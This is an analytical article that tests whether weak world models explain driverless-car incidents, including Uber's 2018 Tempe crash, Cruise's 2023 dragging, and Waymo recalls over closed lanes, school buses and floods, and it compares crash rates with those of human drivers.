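Researchers who hide a ball from a video model know what is behind the screen, but crash investigators have to work out from logs and video what the software had detected, what it inferred and what it would otherwise have done. Almost any crash can be explained afterwards by saying that the car had no world model, so a test is needed that could show when that explanation is wrong.

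### A test for reading incidents

If a weak world model contributed to an incident, the record should contain at least one of these signs:

| Sign | How it appears on the road |
|---|---|
| Forgetting | The car detected something relevant, then drove as if it had not |
| No caution before a blind spot | The car kept its speed past a place where somebody was likely to be hidden |
| Wrong inference about an unseen state | The car acted on a false conclusion about something it couldn't measure directly |
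| Braking for nothing | The car reacted to an obstacle or a manoeuvre that didn't exist |

Other faults can leave the same traces, and some collisions are unavoidable. A sensor may fail, or engineers may have written a bad rule. The software may also rank one danger below another. That was part of the defect described in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, on Waymo cars that drove into motorway construction zones.

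Two questions help to separate these explanations. The first is whether the car, with the same sensors, rules and brakes, would have driven correctly if its software had the missing fact. The Waymo cars in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) would not have, because they detected flooded lanes and still only slowed down. The second is whether the software could have worked out the missing fact from an earlier sensor reading or from context. If it couldn't, a better world model would not have helped.

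Two yes answers support the hypothesis, but they don't rule out other causes, since most crashes have several. They also don't prove that the car needed a better model, because a simpler rule might have prevented the same crash.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software, with one employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents.

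Nothing hid the woman from the sensors. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away at 44 miles per hour (71 km/h). With the half-second response and the brakes assumed in earlier examples, it needed about 38 metres to stop. The software spent most of the remaining time changing its mind about what she was:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
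|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Continues along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Continues along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
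| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it stopped using the positions it had already recorded for her, so it had no estimate of which way she was walking.

Besides losing her movement history, the software relied on assumptions about where each type of object would go, even when a label lasted long enough for it to use her movement again. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for somebody it had continuously classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for jaywalking. Yet Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its human operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the software was driving.

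The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Its engineers were worried about false alarms and had designed the delay to give the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. When it ended, the software calculated that the hardest braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision. In that situation it was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, not to brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour just before it struck the pedestrian.

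This braking rule seems like a rival explanation for the crash, and a rough calculation shows how much it mattered. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from her and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. Braking immediately at its limit of 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to about 18 miles per hour. But the software also limited how fast braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 miles per hour. The braking rules made the outcome worse, but the best chance to prevent the crash came in the four seconds before they applied.

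After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, to treat jaywalking as possible, and to brake in an emergency without the one-second wait. In a simulation of the crash that Uber ran itself, a version from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and predicted that she would cross. It began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her. The newer software also classified her correctly, so the simulation can't show how much of the improvement came from remembering her path.

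The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. While the car was moving, she had spent 34 per cent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak supervision of its operators, among other factors.

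Those findings explain why nobody caught the software's mistake. The mistake itself fits the hypothesis very well, because the car could have stopped if it had correctly predicted the pedestrian's path, and its sensors had already supplied the positions needed for that prediction. But Tempe is a poor example of a machine that only reacts, since the software had a world model of sorts, which tracked her and predicted her movement until the crash. It failed because that model discarded evidence and left out a common kind of behaviour.

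### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to roughly 7 miles per hour.

Cruise commissioned a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, and an engineering firm, Exponent, to investigate. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. After a side impact, it was supposed to move the car out of traffic. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible in one side camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them as part of a person.

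The software had to infer where the woman was after the impact, because no sensor fully showed it. Most of the evidence came from the last second or so before the impact. A person had been directly in front of the car, the car had struck something, and no person had appeared on either side or walked away. Anyone who reasons that people don't vanish would conclude that she was probably under the car or against it. Even a one in a hundred chance of that would have been reason enough to stay still, because staying still would only have blocked a lane.

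The car would also have avoided dragging the woman if it had stayed where it was after any collision that might have involved a person. This much simpler change would not have required the car to know where she was. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded after a collision. The old rule was dangerous because it relied on the software correctly identifying the type of collision, which damage, a blocked view and an unusual scene all made harder.

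The hypothesis therefore explains the second movement well, as a wrong inference and probably also as forgetting. It explains the first impact less well, because another driver put the woman in front of the robotaxi with very little warning. The case is also weaker evidence than Tempe that cars need richer models, because a cautious rule could have been enough.

### The officer who went out of view

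In November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis because of how they respond to people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes a collision that preceded the recall. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, and the collision happened after something temporarily blocked the officer from view. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars.

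If the car moved off once it could no longer see the officer, the case is much like the earlier example of two drives that end with the same view. The car might see a green light and a lorry, while an officer who held up a hand three seconds ago is hidden behind the lorry. A car without memory would go when it should wait.

An officer's instruction is harder to keep track of than a hidden cyclist. Software can update the cyclist's likely position from speed and direction, but an instruction has no position and lasts until the officer changes it or the situation ends. Software that stores the instruction as a property of the officer will lose it when it deletes the officer's track. Storing it as a property of the junction ("somebody is controlling traffic here") would preserve it for longer, but the software would then need a way to determine when normal rules apply again. If it waits too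 long, the car blocks the junction after the officer has left.

The main alternative is that Waymo's software kept the officer in memory but followed a bad rule, which told it to return to the traffic lights after a set time. The difference would matter to an engineer but less to the hypothesis, because a rule about how long an instruction remains valid after the officer is out of sight is part of a hand-built world model. A more important alternative is that the software misread the hand signals before the officer disappeared, in which case the blocked view would not have caused the failure.

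In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan groups the problem with other informal exchanges between road users, such as waving somebody through, and expects Waymo to solve them one at a time, "recall by recall". Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall. The quick repair is good for safety, but it doesn't show whether the cars now remember instructions better in general or only got a fix for this one situation.

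Of the incidents involving Waymo, this is the clearest candidate for forgetting. In the school bus incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), by contrast, cars moved off while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Forgetting fits this incident well, but the evidence is thin. The conclusion would be much firmer if the log showed how long the officer was hidden and what the software did with the instruction during that time.

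### Santa Monica, January 2026

The closest real counterpart to the child behind the van is a crash near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. A child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel hit the child. Waymo reported minor injuries. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the crash happened within two blocks of the school during normal drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

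Waymo's public account emphasised how fast the car reacted. The company said that its software detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge, and that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. It also said, based on its own model of human reactions, that a fully attentive driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour.

The claim is plausible, and the difference is large, since a car at 14 miles per hour has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6. But "the same situation" includes arriving beside the SUV at 17 miles per hour, so the comparison leaves out anything a driver might have done before the child appeared.

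We can estimate the effect of an earlier decision using the braking assumed in previous examples, 7 metres per second squared. At that rate, Waymo's figures imply that the human in its model would start to brake about 0.3 seconds later than the car did. They also imply that the car was only about half a metre short of stopping. In the table, the speeds at 17 miles per hour are Waymo's, and the others follow from this estimate, with the child appearing at the same distance each time:

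| Driver | Speed on approach | Speed on reaching the child |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo car | 17 mph | Under 6 mph |
| Attentive human in Waymo's model | 17 mph | 14 mph |
| Waymo car, slightly slower | 15 mph | Stops in time |
| Same human, slower | 12 mph | Stops in time |
| Same human, faster | 25 mph | 25 mph |

The human driver who approached at 12 miles per hour would have avoided the child despite reacting more slowly, but the one who approached at 25 would not have begun braking before the impact. Whether Waymo's car did better than a human therefore depends heavily on how fast people drive past double-parked cars outside that school at that time of day. Some surely drive faster than 17. A fair comparison would use the range of their approach speeds and their reaction times, because injuries depend on both.

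NHTSA took a similar approach, opening its investigation to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It planned to examine how the software is meant to behave around schools, including whether it keeps to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB opened its own inquiry. Claims Journal mentioned both in late November 2026 but reported no result from either.

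The car couldn't have seen this child earlier, but the school, the hour, the crossing guard and the other children all made it more likely that somebody was behind the SUV. In the earlier invented example, the school and the hour were enough to make slowing down worthwhile.

It is still unclear whether the software used this context. Seventeen miles per hour is not fast, and the car may have slowed because of the school, but it may equally have been following traffic or squeezing past the parked cars. An investigator could replay the approach in simulation without the school, the guard and the other children. If the car passed the SUV at the same speed, it was not using the context to anticipate a hidden child. If it passed faster, the software was anticipating the danger to some extent, and the remaining dispute would be over how much caution is enough.

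So the hypothesis is unproven here. The outcome is consistent with a car that took no caution before a blind spot, but also with one that was somewhat cautious and slightly too fast. Waymo's claim about reaction times doesn't help decide between these explanations.

### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

A car can also lose sight of the road ahead when no object blocks its view. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise. The agency had identified four crashes in which a car using the system entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. In one crash, the Tesla killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

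The first explanation here is a limit of the sensors. Tesla's system relies on cameras, and glare or fog can completely hide a distant person from them. Radar might have detected something the cameras missed. If a pedestrian has never appeared in the data, the system cannot infer their exact position.

But a car can detect when it isn't seeing well. A washed-out or featureless image should make its belief state less certain about what lies ahead. The drivers in Senders's visor experiments responded to uncertainty in this way, slowing down when the blind intervals were longer. If fog limits the view to 40 metres, a car with a half-second response and the usual brakes can travel at up to 20.4 metres per second (46 miles per hour) and still stop within what it can see. At 65 miles per hour it needs about 75 metres to stop.

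This limit requires the software to estimate how far its cameras can see, and to treat an area with no detections as unknown instead of empty. It doesn't require a prediction about any particular pedestrian. NHTSA set out to examine whether Tesla's system had a similar ability, to detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately.

The car's speed would help distinguish the two explanations. If the system detected the poor view, slowed down and still missed somebody, better sensors would be the main remedy. If it kept its normal speed into the glare, it was treating a bad view as a good one and failing to allow for what it could not see. The human supervisors could also have slowed the car, which complicates both readings. Poor sensing explains why the car could not see well, and a weak world model is a reasonable but unconfirmed explanation of why it kept going. Four crashes can't establish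 how often the system makes this mistake, since some cars in such a large fleet will meet fog or low sun every day.

### Braking for nothing

In phantom braking, the opposite mistake, a car brakes hard for no apparent reason, and the vehicle behind may run into it. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. By May it had received 758, according to an NHTSA letter to Tesla that Missy Cummings cites in IEEE Spectrum. She also cites the German newspaper *Handelsblatt*, which reported on 1,500 complaints about braking in Teslas in 2023, and notes that the problem has affected cars from many manufacturers.

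These figures don't give a rate of false braking, because nobody knows how many times the cars braked for nothing or how many miles they drove. The 758 complaints amount to one for every 550 cars, but some drivers never complain, others report the same fault more than once, and news of an investigation prompts more people to complain.

Cummings says the cause is still a mystery and gives a shadow as an example of a possible trigger. Simple detection errors could be enough. If a camera system checks the road ten times a second and wrongly detects an obstacle once in a million checks, a car that brakes at every detection would brake needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving.

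Memory could remove many of these errors. If the lane was empty a tenth of a second ago and nothing has entered it from the side, an object that appears in the middle is probably a mistake. The software can wait for another check or two before braking hard, during which the car travels about 6 metres at motorway speed. This works only if the errors are brief. A shadow stays on the road and can produce the same wrong detection many times in a row, so the software would also have to recognise that the shadow is flat.

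False predictions can cause needless braking too. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi stopped halfway through a left turn because it wrongly predicted that a real car in its view would turn. This incident fits the hypothesis better than most complaints of phantom braking, because investigators identified the wrong prediction behind it.

False alarms are dangerous too, so engineers can't simply make cars brake more readily. Uber's one-second delay in Tempe was meant to avoid phantom braking. A car that slowed wherever a child might be hidden would create a milder version of the problem, and a passenger who saw only a parked van might not be able to tell justified caution from phantom braking. A better world model could reduce both false alarms and missed hazards by making the car's estimates more accurate, whereas changing the braking threshold reduces one but increases the other.

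So far, though, the hypothesis explains little about most phantom braking. The complaints show that cars braked when their drivers saw no reason to, but not whether the cause was a misread shadow, a faulty map, a false prediction or a real hazard that the driver missed. Identifying the cause would require the detections and predictions recorded just before each car braked.

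## Which road failures involved something the car saw but misunderstood?

Unlike most phantom braking, other mistakes clearly involve real things in plain view. Between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's robotaxis drove between traffic cones into closed lanes, passed school buses with flashing lights, and continued into a flooded stretch of road.

For Tempe and Santa Monica, it made sense to ask whether the car would have driven correctly if its software had known one more fact. That question is less useful when the sensors have already picked up the cones, the bus or the water. It helps to look at how a planner compares paths:

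cost of a path = Σ (probability of each outcome × harm of that outcome)

A planner can choose badly because the world model gives it a wrong probability. It can also choose badly because a harm value is wrong, or because engineers wrote a bad rule that overrides the calculation. A bystander may not be able to tell these mistakes apart. The best public evidence about which one occurred is in the recall reports that Waymo filed with NHTSA. The reports are brief and give the company's own account, but they describe what its engineers changed.

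### Cones across the lane

Drivers treat a row of cones as a wall, even when a car could fit through the gaps, because they know the cones mean workers, machinery or missing road further on. In its first recall report to NHTSA on this problem, Waymo lists 13 cars that entered construction zones in the spring of 2026. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, and Rivers describe 11 more incidents from the report on a second recall.

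| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car passes ramp closure signs and enters a construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more cars do the same |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates all its cars that can drive without a human |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
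| 6 November | Waymo updates the software again |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed |

The first recall covered 3,871 cars. According to the recall, the cause was the software "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

The Phoenix case appears to be a failure of recognition, since Waymo says the cars did not recognise the closure signs. Ranking dangers can't help if the software doesn't register that the road is closed. But the road authorities had planned these closures, so accurate maps could have kept the cars out even if they still didn't recognise the signs.

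The Bay Area incidents are harder to classify, because a planner could choose a closed lane either by underestimating the chance of a crash or by misjudging how bad that crash would be. Suppose the chance of a collision is one in 10,000 if the car stays in a crowded merge and one in 1,000 if it enters the closed lane, where there are workers and lorries. A planner that detects only an empty lane might estimate the risk there at one in a million and enter it. A planner with the right probabilities would still enter the lane if its settings treated a scrape in the merge as more than ten times as bad as a crash among the cones. Engineers are unlikely to choose such a setting deliberately, but they could easily produce the same effect by attaching a high penalty to a car moving in from the side and forgetting to attach one to a closed lane.

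A passenger's account in The Washington Times (2026) fits either explanation. Elliot Slade said the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, then drove down the construction lane at 70 miles per hour towards what looked like trucks and police.

Planning too short a distance ahead could also make a closed lane look safe. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 190 metres in six seconds, which is roughly as far ahead as EponaX and Alpamayo-R1 plan. If the crew is working 500 metres beyond the first cones, a six-second prediction made at those cones ends well short of them. Waymo doesn't publish how far ahead its cars plan. Planning further ahead would help only if the prediction included workers the sensors had not yet detected, which requires a general expectation that closed lanes have people in them.

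The June update addressed both stated causes by improving recognition of construction zones and giving them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made the cars slow down for possible construction zones instead of waiting for confirmation.

The cars had been giving construction zones more weight since June, so failed recognition is the more likely cause of the autumn incidents. Wilkins quotes the official description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, with no mention of other hazards. Waymo intended the 6 November update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", which sounds more like keeping cars away from closures than improving how they interpret cones. The second recall, like the one over hand signals, appears to cover Waymo's whole fleet. In late November, Waymo was still working on a remedy and keeping its driverless cars off freeways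 in the meantime.

### Overtaking a police roadblock

In a traffic break, police cars drive slowly across all lanes of a freeway to hold back traffic, usually so that someone can deal with a hazard ahead. In early November 2026, a Waymo car tried to pass a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. It briefly drove onto the shoulder, according to Rivers. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes a widely shared video in which an officer swerved in front of the car to make it slow down.

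Software could track those police cars perfectly and still overtake them. If it treats them as slow vehicles, it will predict their paths, find a gap and pass, as it would with a tractor. To stay behind, it has to infer why they are driving like that, and a strong clue is that all the other drivers are holding back. A simple rule against overtaking police cars would also have prevented the incident, but unless engineers added exceptions, it would leave the robotaxi stuck behind every patrol car parked at the roadside.

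The June update had improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles, but the recall report mentions this only for when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. Neither Potter nor Rivers mentions a construction zone at the traffic break, so the improvement may not have applied there.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesman calls the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones despite the restrictions and repairs that followed the May incidents. The DMV cited the traffic break and three cars that entered a closure on Route 101. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the Route 101 incident to 5 November. The recall report dates an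 incident to 9 November, after the second update, which may be a different one.

Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply. Potter reports that the company must show its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it can return to California's freeways. This requires a general ability, whereas Waymo's updates had mostly dealt with situations that had already gone wrong.

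### Making way for a bus that wasn't moving

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a robotaxi that came out of a side street beside such a bus in Atlanta on 22 September 2025 and stopped. It then drove round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued down the road past the stop arm.

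Waymo traced a series of such incidents to a design feature meant to keep its cars from holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. According to the recall report, also filed with NHTSA, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes determine that it was in the bus's way and start moving to clear the road.

This feature had existed for some time but did not cause the problem until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations for the behaviour between 25 September and 14 November.

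In this case the car's world model wrongly predicted that a bus with its stop arm out was about to pull away. If the prediction had been correct, the software would have had no reason to make way. But the rule was faulty too, because it let the car move off based on a prediction about the bus while a legal stop signal was still showing. Waymo fixed the rule in an update that reached every affected car between 5 and 17 November 2025. The software now prioritizes staying stopped for the bus over making way for it. This is a sensible fix because it should work even when the prediction is wrong.

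It did not end the incidents. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

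The car had stopped correctly, and the mistake came from the person it consulted. Still, software can treat such an answer as evidence instead of an order. Suppose the car is 95 per cent sure that the signals are active, and remote workers answer this question wrongly one time in 50. Bayes' rule then gives:

odds that the signals are active = (0.95 ÷ 0.05) × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) = 0.39

This 28 per cent probability is far too high to drive past a bus that children are boarding. The car could have asked again or waited for the arms to fold in. Waymo hasn't published its software's confidence. If that was only 50 per cent, the answer would have cut the probability to 2 per cent, and it would be better to improve how the software recognises the bus's signals.

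Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports that another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had been adequate, which is not a finding that it failed. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after Waymo said the repair was complete. The inquiry will also look for the causes of these later incidents.

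### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but kept going. NHTSA's files on Waymo's recall of 3,791 cars describe the defect as affecting "higher speed roadways", where a car "may slow but not stop".

Cameras and lidar can detect the surface of water on a road, but not its depth. A car should slow down for a shallow puddle and stop for water deep enough to make a driver lose control. If the software can't tell which it is, slowing down is a poor compromise, because the car could still lose control in deep water. Predicting what would happen at each plausible depth would show this.

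Waymo's software had identified the water as potentially impassable, so the fault was more likely in how it responded than in how it understood the water. Stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind, and engineers may have given that risk too much weight. The recall report gives no reason for the software's different behavior on faster roads, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Waymo first responded on the day of the incident, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This narrowed the operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds and weather conditions in which a system may drive. The restriction protects passengers without changing how the software interprets water, as long as the company can predict where floods will occur. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall.

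### Dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. The company suspended its service that evening. It later said that its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. With so many signals out, the requests piled up and cars waited for answers.

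A queue like this grows quickly once requests arrive faster than people can answer them. If workers can handle 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive each minute, 1,200 are waiting after an hour, and the next car waits 12 minutes. Waymo had introduced the check as a precaution when it had fewer cars.

The cars therefore recognised each dark traffic light but did not infer that there was a power cut. One dark signal could be a broken lamp or a detection error, so it is reasonable to check with a remote worker. When hundreds of signals in the same part of the city go dark within minutes, a power cut is the obvious explanation, and a car approaching the next one has much less reason to check. Waymo said afterwards that it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively, which amounts to adding that inference. It could instead have hired more remote workers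 or dropped the check, and neither change would have required the cars to represent power cuts.

### When a fault comes back

The same kind of incident can happen again after a successful repair, because different faults can cause the same behaviour. After November 2025, Waymo's cars no longer prioritised making way for a school bus over waiting for it, but a wrong answer from a remote worker could still cause them to pass one.

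Fixing failures one case at a time tends to become less effective. Suppose cars enter closed lanes ten times a month. Five of these incidents come from one common arrangement of cones, and the other five come from 500 rare arrangements, each of which causes one incident every 100 months. Fixing the common case halves the total, but fixing ten of the rare ones after that removes only 2 per cent of the remainder. At that stage, the software needs to recognise a closed lane from an unfamiliar combination of clues, such as a few cones, a lorry with a flashing arrow and a lane that everybody else is avoiding.

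The closed-lane incidents of October and November 2026 would fit this pattern if the cars met lane-closure layouts that the June update did not cover. If the layouts were the same as in May, the update was inadequate. Waymo could settle this by publishing the layouts. For now, the new incidents are good evidence that the cars still don't reliably recognise a closed lane, but weaker evidence about the cause.

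Improving the general model instead isn't always safe. The August 2025 release changed how the cars predicted other road users everywhere, and as a result they began driving past school buses. A narrow rule is easier to test and less likely to affect other behavior. A company probably needs fixed rules for signals with a clear legal meaning and a broader model for everything else.

While a company looks for a remedy, it must decide whether to keep its cars on the road. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman asks what should make a company take its cars off the road when there is proof that they are breaking traffic law. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running. Waymo refused, and told Axios that it believed its recent software changes were sufficient (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix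 illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The incidents in January and March are evidence that they were not. Waymo did restrict where its cars could go while it looked for a remedy for their problems with floods and closed freeway lanes.

Waymo describes the November recalls as "standard steps" in its approach to safety and told Potter that the freeway episodes were "largely isolated incidents". It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and no collisions from the school bus fault. The company says it has made significant improvements around school buses and has received no school bus citations since March 2026.

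It matters that nobody was injured, but "isolated" poorly describes seven cars entering closed lanes on the same day. After one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly, but robotaxis running the same software are likely to repeat the mistake until somebody intervenes. So the 13 incidents in April and May, which happened on only three dates, are not 13 independent pieces of evidence.

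### How many chances there were to get it wrong

Thirteen cars entered construction zones over 38 days in the spring, and there were another 11 incidents over 40 days in the autumn. Waymo hasn't published its freeway mileage for either period, so we can't tell from these counts whether the rate per mile improved. It would have fallen by more than half if the cars drove twice as many freeway miles in the autumn, but it might have risen if they drove fewer.

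The finding that most of the school bus incidents came after the repair has the same weakness. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while nearly a year passed between the repair and the new inquiry. If there had been 10 incidents in those two months and 15 in the next nine school months, most would have come after the repair even though the monthly rate had fallen by two-thirds. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the regulator marked the totals as confidential, so outsiders can't do this calculation with the real numbers.

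Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025. At that rate, the 12 citations amount to roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. This figure is hard to interpret because the mileage includes night driving, when school buses aren't running, and a car that passes a bus illegally gets a citation only if a camera or an officer records the violation.

The number of stopped school buses the cars met would be much more informative, and NHTSA asked for it in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). A fair comparison would also need the same figure for human drivers. On 12 January in Austin, six vehicles passed the stopped bus, and only one was a Waymo.

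## How can driverless cars have low crash rates despite these gaps?

Safe driving doesn't seem to require a world model as good as a person's. Waymo's cars have entered closed lanes and passed school buses, yet they don't crash often. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 180 instead of just over 1,000. They had three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, compared with an expected 58.

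### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and official mileage estimates from the places where it operates, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. About 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human crash rate to include them. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense parts of a city have more crashes per mile.

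The result is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.67 for Waymo. Without the first adjustment, the human rate would be 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower.

The reduction depends heavily on the type of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
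| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

The pedestrian row is the most relevant to the child behind the van. In older US government figures, something blocked the driver's view in 13 per cent of pedestrian crashes. If that share applies here, human drivers would have hit and injured about 12 pedestrians they could not see in time. Waymo's cars had seven pedestrian crashes in total, including any where nothing blocked the view. The national share may not fit these cities, and the difference between seven and 12 could be chance, but nothing here suggests that Waymo's cars handle blind spots worse than people do.

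Rear-end crashes fell least. They include cases in which another driver runs into the Waymo, which its software can do little to prevent.

### Checks by outsiders

Peer-reviewed journals have published Waymo's method and its results for 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles, but the company did the research itself. The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports on driverless cars from July 2021 to December 2024. To account for unreported human crashes, they dropped the driverless crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police, rather than adding missing crashes to the human count. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same urban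 areas.

The two studies disagree most about San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Unreported crashes explain only a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from location, since the lower figure covers the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo's gives more weight to the busy districts it serves. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 would still be 47 per cent below the lower figure. Its cars therefore do seem to have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but how many fewer depends on which streets are used for the comparison.

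Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. Nobody was inside in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect across several companies. About 28 per cent of the crashes of driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66 per cent of the crashes of human-driven cars. Among occupied driverless cars the share was 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap in severity. But they can't explain most of Waymo's advantage. Its airbags go off whether or not anybody is on board, and crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle also fell by 82 per cent.

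Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries than human drivers had. Compared with people driving recent cars with driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. The reinsurer Swiss Re led the analysis in collaboration with Waymo, so it is only partly independent.

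### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

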